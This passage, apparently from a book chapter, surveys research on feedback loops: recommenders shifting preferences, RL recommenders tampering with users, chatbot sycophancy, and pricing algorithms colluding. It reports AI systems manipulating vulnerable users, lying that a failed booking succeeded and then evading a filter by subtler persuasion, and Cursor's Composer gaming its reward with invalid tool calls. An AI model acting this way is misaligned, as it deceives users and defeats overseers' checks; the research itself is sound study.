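Neither model needs a recommender that plans ahead. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) found that even a simulated recommender optimizing only for the next click pushed users' preferences towards a single point. One trained for long-term engagement, which has an incentive to make users easier to satisfy, did so more strongly. They added that nobody had yet measured how much this happens on real platforms.

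### What people see on real platforms

To test what a recommender offers without involving people, researchers can create automated accounts, give each a viewing history, and record the recommendations. In a 2023 audit of YouTube, Muhammad Haroon and colleagues used 100,000 such accounts. They found that recommendations tended to match the politics of the videos an account had watched. Extremist and conspiratorial channels also became more common as accounts followed successive recommendations, especially for accounts with very right-wing histories.

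Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues reached a more reassuring conclusion in 2024. Their bots first replayed the viewing histories of real users. Some bots then watched the videos those users chose next, while others followed YouTube's recommendations by a fixed rule. On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan material than the users did, and the gap was largest for heavy consumers of partisan videos.

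The two audits conflict less than they first seem to, because a recommender can lean towards a viewer's politics and still recommend more moderate content than the viewer would choose. But a bot can only measure how the recommender responds to a viewer, not how the viewer changes in response, because it has no interests that could drift.

Facebook's own data show that users' feeds lean towards their own politics but don't exclude the other side. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, found that in 2020 the median American user got 50.4% of their feed content from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups, and 14.7% from sources on the other side. About a fifth of users got more than three quarters from like-minded sources. These figures reflect both ranking and people's choice of friends, so they don't show how much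 the algorithm contributed.

### What people come to believe

The largest experiments on attitudes took place on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election, when outside academics worked with Meta, which owns both. Nyhan and colleagues reduced like-minded content for some of 23,377 Facebook users for three months. Such content made up 36.2% of what these users saw, compared with 53.7% in the control group, and they also saw less uncivil language. None of eight measures of political attitudes changed detectably, and the researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more.

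*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports a parallel experiment that replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one. People spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content, but their attitudes did not change significantly over three months. Showing people fewer reshared posts made no difference to their attitudes either, according to *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, a Niskanen Center podcast interview with Guess.

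Two later experiments on X, formerly Twitter, did find effects, and both ran without the company's help. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) built a browser extension that reordered people's feeds as they loaded. A language model identified posts hostile to the other party or to democratic norms. The experiment, which *Science* published in 2025, had 1,256 participants and ran for ten days in the summer of 2024, with feeds reordered for the last seven days. When the extension moved hostile posts far down the feed, participants' exposure to them fell by 91%, and their feelings towards the other party warmed by 2.1 degrees on a 100-degree scale. Adding hostile posts cooled those feelings by 2.5 degrees. The estimates are quite uncertain, and the first has a range of 0.15 to 4.06 degrees.

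In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested X's ranking as the company designed it. They assigned 4,965 American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm moved views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, 25% of those who switched called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed. Switching the algorithm off had no measurable effect on people who had been using it.

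Gauthier and colleagues attribute this asymmetry to the accounts people follow. The algorithm showed more posts by political activists and 58% fewer by news organisations. People new to it began to follow conservative activists, and people who switched it off kept following the same accounts, so they still saw the material they found most engaging. If this explanation is right, the Meta experiments may have found no effect because they too changed the feeds of people whom an algorithm had already influenced. The evidence is not conclusive. Only about 1,200 participants started on the chronological feed, and they had chosen it, so they may differ from other users in ways the researchers could not measure.

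The shift on X is about as large as the smallest effect that Nyhan and colleagues could rule out, so their results are compatible with slightly weaker effects on Facebook. Unlike the other X experiment, Gauthier and colleagues found no change in hostility between the parties. The results may differ because removing nearly all hostile posts is a much more targeted change than swapping one whole feed for another.

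None of these studies found the runaway interests seen in the simulations. They measured political opinions over days or months, whereas Jiang and colleagues modelled a taste for particular items over thousands of recommendations. They also changed the feeds of only a few thousand people on platforms with hundreds of millions of users, so the people who write posts had no reason to adjust, and the ranking models kept learning mostly from everyone else. Such experiments can measure how a feed affects individual users, but they miss most of the effects of changing a whole platform.

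### How operators and regulators manage the loop

The simplest tool is exploration, in which the operator reserves some recommendation slots for items for which the model's predictions are uncertain. It serves the same purpose as the probing signal in adaptive control and has a similar drawback, since people see some things they don't want. Exploration is a good remedy for biased data, but its effect on changing preferences is less certain, given what a little noise did in the simulations.

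Operators also keep some users, called a holdout group, on an older or simpler system for comparison. When Twitter introduced its ranked feed in 2016, it kept about 1% of users on the chronological one. Ferenc Huszár and colleagues later used this group to show that ranking amplified right-leaning politicians more than left-leaning ones in six of the seven countries they studied. But people in a holdout group still read posts by authors who have learned what the algorithm promotes, so the comparison probably understates the algorithm's total effect.

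A third approach is to ask people what they think. YouTube surveys a sample of viewers about whether a video was worth their time, trains a model to predict everyone else's answers, and uses the predictions in its ranking. This helps separate what people value from what they merely click on. But the people who answer have spent years with the recommender, and it may have changed their standards as well as their habits.

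Carroll and colleagues propose checking a recommender before anyone uses it. A model trained on past behaviour forecasts how users' preferences would shift under the new system, and the operator compares this with the shift under random recommendations, which stand in for having no recommender. In simulation, penalising departures from that baseline reduced unwanted shifts while keeping users engaged. An obvious difficulty is that the behaviour model has to predict how people will respond to a system nobody has used yet.

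The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommenders in their terms and conditions. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer at least one feed that doesn't rely on profiling, assess and reduce the systemic risks their design creates, pay for independent audits, and give approved researchers access to data. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover.

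Enforcement has moved faster on disclosure than on ranking. The European Commission's first fine under the Digital Services Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, was for misleading verification badges, a poor advertising archive and obstacles to researchers. In January 2026 the Commission extended an investigation of X to cover its switch to a recommender built on the AI model Grok. In February 2026 it took the preliminary view that TikTok's addictive design broke the law, citing infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and the app's highly personalised recommender.

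Courts can enforce the Act too. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to stop returning Dutch users to the profiled feed after they had chosen another one. If Gauthier and colleagues are right about the asymmetry, the option to switch feeds protects people best when they use it early, since a chronological feed still shows posts from the accounts the algorithm led them to follow.

### Measuring a loop from inside it

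The assumption that the environment is independent of the system fails here too, and the effects last longer than they did on the Millennium Bridge. The bridge's walkers returned to their usual gait once the deck was still, but an audience remembers what it has been shown, so stopping the algorithm does not restore the earlier conditions.

The failure also makes the influence hard to detect. In the watch-time example with s = 0.5, the model settles on a correct prediction of 20 minutes, but people watch 10 of those minutes only because of the prediction. A video that people would watch for 20 minutes without any promotion would leave the same record. Perdomo (2025) proved in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that social events can always be predicted accurately, however strongly the predictions influence people, and that such predictions are often undesirable.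 Accurate predictions are therefore no evidence that a platform has left its users unchanged.

We can tell the two videos apart while the model's predictions are still changing. Hardt shows that the strength of the feedback is the ratio of two successive changes in the predictions, adjusted for any penalty. The predictions 10, 15 and 17.5 rise by 5 and then by 2.5, which gives 0.5. Once the predictions stop changing, we can no longer calculate the ratio, just as a controller cannot identify a plant that it holds perfectly steady. The calculation also fails if people's tastes or the strength of the feedback change between rounds for some other reason, as they usually do.

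A regulator could instead measure influence directly. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023), a survey of the field, discusses performative power as possible evidence in antitrust cases. Performative power is roughly how much a platform can change what people do by changing its algorithm. Measuring it would show that a platform can influence people's behavior, which is easier to establish than whether it has harmed them. Showing harm requires a comparison with what those people would have wanted or believed without the recommender, and there may be few suitable people left to compare them with. In the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, 76% of the participants were already using the algorithmic feed at the start. If the researchers had recruited only from that group, they would have reported that X's algorithm had no effect on political views.

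## When a learner begins to exploit its influence on users

A recommender can change its audience even when nothing in its training favours the change. It can also learn to exploit that influence, because changing people is sometimes an easier way to score well than predicting them. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, pointed out that a system scored on how accurately it predicts clicks can improve its score either by predicting better or by making people easier to predict, for instance by driving away those with unusual tastes.

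Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a learner's input data caused by the learner's own outputs. The shift can be welcome. When a system warns drivers of collisions, they can avoid the crashes it predicted, which is what the system is for. A news site can also cause a shift by narrowing its readers' interests, which makes its predictions more accurate, but its owner wanted better predictions of the interests readers already had.

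Krueger and colleagues say that an incentive is present if a behaviour would improve the learner's score. The incentive is revealed if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would learn the behaviour more often than chance, and hidden if not. The learner pursues the incentive if it actually behaves that way.

Suppose a video site scores its model on accuracy, and chess players are harder to predict than gardeners. Driving the chess players away would raise the model's score, so there is an incentive to do it. The incentive stays hidden from a model that learns only from its error on the current click, because that error doesn't depend on who visits tomorrow. Engineers may reveal the incentive if they add a second process that keeps whichever models scored best over a month. Even then, a model might not pursue it, because working out which videos put chess players off could be too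 difficult.

### A prediction test with a shortcut

Krueger and colleagues built very small tests to find out which training methods reveal such incentives. In the first, a learner predicts two numbers, A and B, in every round. B always has mean zero and variance 1. A has mean zero and variance σ², unless the learner's previous prediction for B was above 0.5, in which case A is exactly zero. The learner is scored on its squared error, where lower is better.

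For a number that averages zero, the expected squared error is the number's variance plus the square of the prediction. A learner that always predicts zero for both has an average error of

σ² + 1

A learner that predicts zero for A and just over 0.5 for B has an average error of about

0 + 1 + 0.5² = 1.25

If σ² is 1, the shortcut cuts the error from 2 to 1.25. The learner predicts B slightly worse and makes A trivial to predict.

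Plain gradient descent ignores the shortcut. It adjusts b, the prediction for B, using the slope of the current round's error, which doesn't include b's effect on the next round's A. That slope averages 2b, so each adjustment tends to pull b back towards zero.

The researchers then added population-based training, which tunes settings such as the learning rate by training many learners side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, then varies every learner's settings slightly. Because the learners train on noisy targets, some learners' predictions for B land above 0.5 by chance. Those learners have a smaller error in the next round, so the method is more likely to copy them. With large populations, the learners often ended up using the shortcut, while learners trained without this method almost never did, even though the measure of error was the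 same.

### Playing against an earlier self

The second test is a prisoner's dilemma in which the learner plays each round against its own previous move. Its reward depends on both moves:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated | ½ | 0 |

Defecting always earns the learner ½ more reward in the current round but lowers its reward in the next round by 1. A learner that always cooperates averages 0 per round, and one that always defects averages −½. Krueger and colleagues set the learner to count only the current reward, so it should defect. Defection is the safe result because a learner that cooperates gives up reward now to improve its own future conditions.

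Ordinary learners defected, but population-based training often produced cooperation, especially with large populations and short intervals. This happened even when selection took place after every round, so selection over longer periods can't be the whole explanation. The proposed explanation is that selection also favors cooperators because a learner that is cooperating now probably cooperated in the previous round too, and is now receiving the benefit.

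The same correlation can mislead a learner with no selection process. Q-learning, a standard method, estimates the reward that follows each action. In 10 of 30 runs, it cooperated most of the time. It had recorded the rewards of cooperating mostly in rounds after it had cooperated, and the rewards of sustained defection mostly in rounds after it had defected, so its averages hid the advantage of defecting. This result required a contrived start, with an invented memory of defection and a forced cooperative opening, without which Q-learning always defected.

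Krueger and colleagues' remedy is context swapping, which moves learners between several copies of the environment. When a learner sacrifices immediate reward, the later benefit goes to whichever learner arrives next, so selection no longer favours the sacrifice. In both tests, context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of plain learners. The main exception was a population of ten with selection after every round, where learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

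Swapping failed in a more realistic simulation, a news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing users an article raises their interest in its topic, and they visit more often when the top article appeals to them more. The audience therefore changes with any learner, and after a few hundred steps it typically consists of one type of user. Population-based training made the predictions accurate sooner, but it also shifted the audience faster and changed users' interests more. Compared with plain learners at the same accuracy, learners trained this way caused more shift when accuracy was above about 60% and less when it was below.

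Krueger and colleagues think swapping recommenders between simulated audiences doesn't suit this setting, because the audiences become less alike over time and a recommender that works for one may be wrong for the next. This is a serious limit, since real groups of users differ from the start.

### Recommenders that plan ahead

Unlike population-based training, which reveals the incentive to influence users by accident, long-horizon reinforcement learning reveals it by design, because it trains a system to maximise its total reward over many steps, including reward that depends on how its earlier actions affected the user.

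Carroll and colleagues measured the damage in simulation by scoring people's choices against preferences other than the ones they ended up with. If a recommender turns a jazz lover into a techno fan and then plays techno, her engagement is high, but the same tracks score low when judged by her original taste or by the taste she would have developed with random recommendations. The difference between the scores estimates the induced preference shift, which is how much the recommender changed what she wants.

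| Simulated recommender | Engagement | Valued by original preferences | Valued by preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next click only | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

An operator who looked only at engagement would choose the long-term recommender, which does worst on the other two measures. The penalised version does well on those measures partly because its training directly rewarded doing so. Carroll and colleagues say they chose a setting in which reinforcement learning would act on its incentive, so the figures show that this can happen, but not how often.

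The model that forecasts users' preferences can also overrate the recommender it should help detect. When Carroll and colleagues trained recommenders on it and added up the three scores, it estimated the unpenalised recommender's total at 7.17, when the true total was 3.36. Its estimate for the penalised recommender was nearly right, at 15.15 against 15.52, so it still ranked the two correctly.

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) define the problem more precisely in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*. A recommender exploits user tampering if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what it would have learned to recommend under the same training had recommendations not affected users' later preferences. This test is causal and doesn't depend on what the system intends.

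Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a recommender that chose 30 articles in a row from left-wing, centrist and right-wing sources. A strongly left-wing user began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the other two kinds. Following research on polarisation, they assumed that seeing articles from the opposing side makes people more attached to their own side, raising their chance of clicking on its articles to a maximum of 75%.

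A Q-learning recommender learned to exploit this. With left-wing users, it used roughly the first quarter of the session to identify their politics. It then showed them mostly right-wing articles, which they seldom clicked on, and switched in the second half to left-wing articles, which they now clicked on more. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It showed the centrist, whom it could not polarise, the kind of articles he already liked.

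The recommender was only a record of how much reward tended to follow each choice in each situation, although its behavior looks like a strategy. Tampering also brought little extra reward, since a simple program that recommended at random for ten articles and then stuck with the most successful source earned about as much. Repeated training still led back to tampering, so an operator cannot assume that a system will leave its users alone just because it has little to gain from influencing them.

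### Chatbots trained on approval

Chatbot developers also use people's reactions as a reward, and in this case the evidence comes from real users. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April.

This behaviour is called sycophancy. Researchers often use the word more narrowly, as *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) does, to mean a tendency to endorse a user's false belief when the prompt signals that belief.

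According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed memory, and used newer data. Each change had looked beneficial alone. The company believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, so the assumption that parts are separable failed too.

Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off. But the automated evaluations looked good, none of the launch checks measured sycophancy, and the users who tried the model liked it, so OpenAI released it. Measuring whether users like a model is a weak check on training that rewarded the model for being liked.

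In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. That might help, since people can tire of flattery. But the recommender simulations suggest that a long-term reward can also favour changing what satisfies people.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a more controlled test that Meta ran on real users of its own chatbot. Meta trained a model to predict which replies would get a "Love" reaction, a heart that users gave to about one message in a thousand. It used those predictions as a reward alongside helpfulness and safety, and tested each version on at least a million prompts. A small weight on the predictions raised the rate of Love reactions by 9.7%, and a weight three times as large raised it by 28%. In separate automated scoring,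 helpfulness fell by 4% with the smaller weight and 16% with the larger one.

The chatbot also began to say goodbye for no reason. People often leave a heart as they end a conversation, so messages containing "bye" had been twice as likely as average to receive one. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8% in the most heavily trained version. In one conversation, that version answered gibberish with repeated farewells.

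Other evidence suggests that users may reward worse things than farewells. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found that users of the chatbot Claude tended to rate real conversations more highly when those conversations had the potential to disempower them. But the ratings covered whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different reply.

Approval training does not explain all sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of open models, from the first stage of training to release. Models that had only learned to predict text already deferred to claims in the prompt, and more to a professor's than to an unreliable source's. The habit of dropping a stated answer when the user objects was mostly absent at that stage but appeared in every version with later training. Later training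 includes imitating example answers as well as learning from preferences, so even this habit need not come from approval alone.

### Where these models stop being non-strategic

The chatbot that kept saying goodbye was not strategic. Training reinforced a word that was correlated with hearts, and the model did not need to predict how anyone would react. But a language model, unlike a table of rewards, has learned a great deal about people from text and could use that knowledge to choose replies by their likely effect.

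Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, came closest to observing a learner begin to exploit its influence on users. They trained small language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model acted as a therapist, and some users approved when it encouraged harmful behaviour such as drug use. Even when only 2% of users responded this way, the model learned to recognise them from the conversation and encourage the harmful behaviour, while it gave everyone else appropriate advice.

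When Williams and colleagues let a trained model write out its reasoning before replying, it often planned to manipulate or deceive the user, nearly always for the user's supposed good. If that reasoning determined the reply, the model was strategic towards its users. The researchers are cautious because written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer. Training had rewarded replies produced without written reasoning, so the model may have been justifying habits it already had.

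Being strategic towards users also differs from being strategic towards operators. In another setting, the chatbot learned to tell users it had made a booking when its booking tool had failed. The researchers then used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The chatbot stopped lying but learned to talk people out of booking, for instance by raising doubts about the weather at their destination.

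The assumption that a system won't adapt in response to correction fails here, because the operator's filter led to a subtler version of the fault. This could happen without the chatbot knowing about the filter, because training stopped reinforcing the lies but kept reinforcing any other behavior that pleased users and passed the filter.

None of this required longer planning, since most of the conversations lasted one or two exchanges. Williams and colleagues tried conversations of up to ten exchanges and saw no significant increase in harm, but their training was unstable at that length, so the result is weak evidence about what would happen with better methods.

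### Training details that change the behaviour

Whether a system exploits its influence can depend on a training detail that looks unrelated to its purpose, so inspecting the stated objective is not enough. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes an example from Cursor, a company that makes programming software. Cursor retrains its coding model, Composer, on the reactions of real users as often as every five hours. Composer works by calling tools, for example to read a file, and engineers had discarded any example with an invalid call as bad data. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because those examples never counted against it.

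It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. The engineers noticed that it was editing less and changed the reward. They fixed the first fault by counting broken calls as failures.

Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make this kind of cheating harder to get away with, because people trying to finish a job notice when a tool fails. This is plausible for code, which either works or doesn't. The argument is weaker for flattery, because many users reward it.

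The users a chatbot is trained on can matter as much as the reward. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on the emotional reactions of simulated users and varied only the share of users who privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They tested it on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were at fault in a dispute, using the forum's verdicts as the standard.

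Before training, the model sided with about 34% of the posters who were at fault. That figure hardly changed when none of the training users were validation-seekers, but it rose by three to four points for every ten percentage points of users who were. The model became more likely to side with everyone, including people who had asked it to say if they were wrong. The rate rose by 11 points for them and by 13 points for people who hadn't asked.

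When the model could see each user's goal during training, the same reward had a different effect. The model told at least 96% of validation-seekers that they were not in the wrong, whether or not they were at fault, and became stricter with at-fault posters who had other goals. This fits the therapy experiment, where the conversation contained clues about the user.

Standard tests did not detect the change. The trained models' scores on a common sycophancy benchmark stayed within about four points of the original model's, while their rate of siding with at-fault posters rose by 6 to 25 points. Williams and colleagues had also found that their most harmful models often scored no worse on such benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues recommend that developers audit and report the mix of users in training, just as they would for the reward.

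## Pricing algorithms that learn to keep prices high

Recommenders and chatbots adapt to people, while pricing algorithms also adapt to one another. In simulations, two sellers' programs can learn to keep prices high and to respond to a price cut with a price war, as members of a cartel might. Neither program has a model of its rival, so it is hard to tell whether their behaviour is strategic or only looks that way.

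A cartel seems to need such a model. If two shops charge the same high price, either can win customers by charging slightly less. The high price lasts only if each shop expects that cutting its price would start a price war and lose it more money than the cut brought in. Many economists therefore use "collusion" only for high prices sustained by rewards and punishments. The Amazon booksellers' runaway prices wouldn't count, because each seller set its price at a fixed multiple of the other's.

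### How a Q-learning seller works

Most of the simulations use Q-learning, which keeps a table of scores. Each row is a situation s, each column is an action a, and the score Q(s, a) estimates the total future profit from taking that action in that situation. After each action, the program updates one score:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)·Q(s, a) + α·[π + δ·max Q(s′, a′)]

Here π is the profit just earned, s′ is the new situation, and the last term is the highest score in that situation's row. The learning rate α sets the weight of new evidence, and the discount factor δ sets the weight of future profit.

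Suppose α is 0.15, δ is 0.95 and the old score is 6.00. The seller earns 0.32 and lands in a situation whose best score is 6.20. The new score is 0.85 × 6.00 + 0.15 × (0.32 + 0.95 × 6.20), or about 6.03. The program usually takes the action with the highest score, but sometimes picks one at random to learn about the alternatives.

The formula has no term for a rival. A rival's reaction affects a score only through the profits and situations that follow.

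### A price war between two tables

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) let two Q-learning sellers compete in a simulated market. Each unit cost 1 to make. Ordinary competition would have led to a price of about 1.47, and a monopolist would have charged about 1.93. The sellers chose among 15 prices across roughly that range, and each remembered only the two prices from the previous period. Each seller kept a score for every price it could choose in each of the 225 possible situations, or 3,375 scores in all. Both sellers chose at random at first, then did so less and less often.

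The researchers measured success by the profit gain,

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

which is 0 under ordinary competition and 1 under a perfect cartel. In their main experiment, of 1,000 runs, it averaged 85%. It stayed between 70% and 90% as they varied the learning rate and the amount of exploration. With three sellers it fell to 64%, and with four to 56%.

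To find out why neither seller undercut the other, Calvano and colleagues forced one of them to cut its price for one period. Suppose both charge 1.78 and one is forced down to 1.58. By the model's demand formula, that seller's profit rises from about 0.32 to 0.35. In the next period, both sellers typically charge about 1.55, and the seller that was forced to cut earns only about 0.25. Prices then climb back, usually within five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the seller lost more from the cut than it gained.

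Calvano and colleagues concluded that the programs had learned to punish price cuts. When the researchers removed the sellers' memory of past prices, without which they could not punish a cut, most of the extra profit disappeared. After a small forced cut, both sellers cut further before prices recovered, which would be odd if prices were drifting back to a resting point.

A table can produce this pattern without any reasoning about the rival. If price cuts have usually led to situations with poor profits, the scores for cutting end up low, so the seller avoids cuts.

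### Doubts about the punishment

One objection is that the learning takes too long to matter. With typical settings, the sellers needed about 850,000 periods to settle, or eight years at one price change every five minutes. But prices began to rise much earlier, and newer methods are faster. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) found that they can reach a collusive outcome within 50,000 periods, or about six months at the same pace. Learned punishments made one-period price cuts unprofitable in only 36% of its simulations.

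The result also depends on the algorithm. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a survey, reports that Q-learners do not collude if they keep exploring enough. It also reports little evidence that firms use Q-learning to set prices. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), an earlier review, describes an experiment in which a faster learner exploited a Q-learner instead of colluding with it.

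Critics also argue that the high prices come from poor exploration. A Q-learner updates only the score of the price it charged. If a low price earned little early on, perhaps because the rival's price was also low, its score can stay low long after conditions have changed. John Asker and colleagues tested a version of this explanation with sellers that ignored future profits. When these sellers also updated the scores of prices they had not charged, using what those prices would have earned, prices fell to the competitive level.

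Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, examined the punishment. They trained 1,024 pairs of sellers in nearly the same market and reproduced the price war. They then froze the sellers' learned rules so that they no longer updated, and tested the sellers again.

First they forced one seller to raise its price to the monopoly level. In 960 pairs, the other seller responded by cutting its price, much as it did after an undercut. This doesn't rule out punishment, since a cartel could punish any departure from the agreed price. But in 914 pairs, all 225 situations led back to the same price or cycle of prices, so prices would have recovered from any disturbance.

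They next matched each seller with one from another run. Their price-based measure of collusion, on the same scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.67 to 0.13. They also matched the sellers with a scripted rival that would keep its price high until a seller undercut it, then charge the competitive price forever. Within four periods, 77% of the sellers had undercut this rival, and they never restored the high price.

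Finally, they calculated each seller's most profitable plan against its actual partner. These plans earned an average of 17.5% more than the sellers were earning. Cutting the price once and then returning to the old rule did not increase profit, but a longer plan that anticipated the partner's reactions did. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that prices stay high because the sellers never try the profitable deviations.

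This is hard to reconcile with the original study, which found that in about half of the runs both sellers were playing a best response to each other. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found one such pair in 1,024. They think the earlier check considered only one-step improvements, but Calvano and colleagues describe it as a comparison with the full best response. Differences in training explain at most part of the disagreement. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso retrained five pairs under the original stopping rule, the available gain shrank but was still 10.4%.

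The two studies do agree that coordination is specific to the pair of sellers that learned it. Calvano and colleagues had also rematched their sellers, with learning switched on, and the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20% before the new pairs learned to coordinate. *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents* (2026) reports a randomised experiment in which learning agents reached higher prices when they kept the same partner. A platform's operator often decides which sellers compete with each other, so it may be able to lower prices by rematching them too often for new pairs to learn to coordinate.

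### High prices without threats

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) proved that prices can be high even when no seller is threatening another and no seller is making a mistake that a better algorithm would correct. The dispute over punishment matters because of the common view that high prices without threats must come from such a mistake.

In the simplest model, two sellers with no production costs compete for a customer who will pay up to 1 and buys from the cheaper seller. Competition should push the price close to zero. Seller A uses a no-regret algorithm, which over many rounds earns nearly as much as the best single price would have earned in hindsight. Seller B ignores A and draws a random price between 0 and 1 in every round.

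If A charges p, it makes the sale with probability 1 − p and earns p(1 − p) on average. Its average earnings are highest at p = ½, so A learns to charge about ½ and earns ¼. B makes the sale whenever its random price is below ½, and earns ⅛ on average. The customer therefore pays ⅜ on average, even though B never reacts to A and so poses no threat of retaliation.

B can do better with a different spread of random prices. Suppose B's price is at or above any level p between c and 1 with probability c/p. A then earns c at any price in that range, so B needs only a tiny adjustment to make A choose the highest price. B earns c·ln(1/c), which is highest when c is 1/e, or about 0.37. Both sellers then earn about 0.37 and the customer pays about 0.74, which matches the numerical result from Arunachaleswaran and colleagues.

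The theorem applies when one seller uses any no-regret algorithm and its rival earns at least as much as it would by pricing at random. If A's algorithm meets a stricter version of the no-regret condition, there is a fixed distribution of prices for B such that neither seller could gain noticeably by switching to another algorithm. The high prices in this case don't involve threats or a failure to optimise.

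But when both sellers use common no-regret algorithms, prices fall to the competitive level. An inspector who tested A's program against a copy of itself would therefore find nothing wrong. Whether a program is competitive depends on what its rival is running, so the assumption of separable parts fails here in a new way.

### German petrol stations

The best field evidence comes from Germany, where petrol stations must report every price change to a public authority. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, used the prices of every station in the country from 2016 to 2018. Pricing software that learns became widely available there in 2017, but stations don't announce when they adopt it. The researchers therefore looked for sudden changes in how each station set prices, such as how often it changed them and how quickly it responded to a rival. They counted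 a station as an adopter if at least two of these changes occurred within four weeks.

Stations that adopt the software may differ from those that don't, for instance by having better managers. The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, because a brand's head office can subsidise software for reasons unrelated to any one station.

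Stations that adopted the software but had no competitor in their postcode saw no significant change in their margins, the gap between retail and wholesale prices. In areas with two stations, margins didn't change if only one adopted it and rose by about 38% if both did. The final version of the study (Assad et al., 2024, *Journal of Political Economy*) extends this result to areas with three stations, where margins rose only if all three adopted it. If margins had risen simply because the software was better at predicting demand, lone stations should have benefited too.

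Margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted the software, which fits slow learning. After adoption, stations became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to match a price increase. The simulated sellers reacted to increases and cuts alike, so the software at the stations was probably doing something different. Matching a cut is weak evidence of punishment in any case, because ordinary competitors do it too.

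No one outside the firms knows which programs the stations used, but Harrington (2024) notes that German stations widely adopted software from one developer, a2i Systems. If neighbouring stations had the same supplier, margins may have risen because of the shared software, not because separate programs learned to coordinate.

### Learning traders

*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates a financial market in which several learning programs have private information about an asset's value. Such a trader makes more money by trading cautiously, because large orders move the price and reveal what it knows. Competition normally forces these traders to trade more aggressively. In the simulation, the programs all learned to trade cautiously and earned more than competing traders would, without agreement, communication or intent.

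They did so in two ways. In the first, a program trades cautiously until a price move suggests that a rival has been too aggressive, and then trades aggressively itself. This resembles a threat, and it should work best when there is little random trading, because otherwise a program can't distinguish a rival's order from noise.

The second route is a learning bias that all the programs share. For example, a program might lose money on a large order because of bad luck. It then gives large orders a lower score and stops placing them, so it never learns that they are usually profitable. If every program makes this mistake, they all trade cautiously, and each earns more than it would if the others had learned correctly. A regulator could not tell from profits alone which route the programs had taken, but more exploration would probably weaken the second.

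### Language models that set prices

Language models learn about pricing from their training text, so they don't need hundreds of thousands of periods to learn about it in a market. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had models set prices in a simulated market, with no instruction to collude. The models soon charged more than the competitive price, and small differences in the wording of their instructions affected how much more they charged.

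The models also wrote down plans between rounds that sometimes mentioned the risk of starting a price war. A Q-learner's table contains no such plans. If a plan guides the next price, the model is strategic towards its rival, but whether the plan does so is as uncertain as it was for the chatbots trained on approval.

*Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a process that makes the plans harder to interpret. The agents set prices and keep notes, and after each round an optimiser rewrites their shared instruction, which starts out empty. Prices stabilised at a high level, although the final instruction was generic. The strategy might lie in the agents' reasoning, in the optimiser's selection of instructions, or in both.

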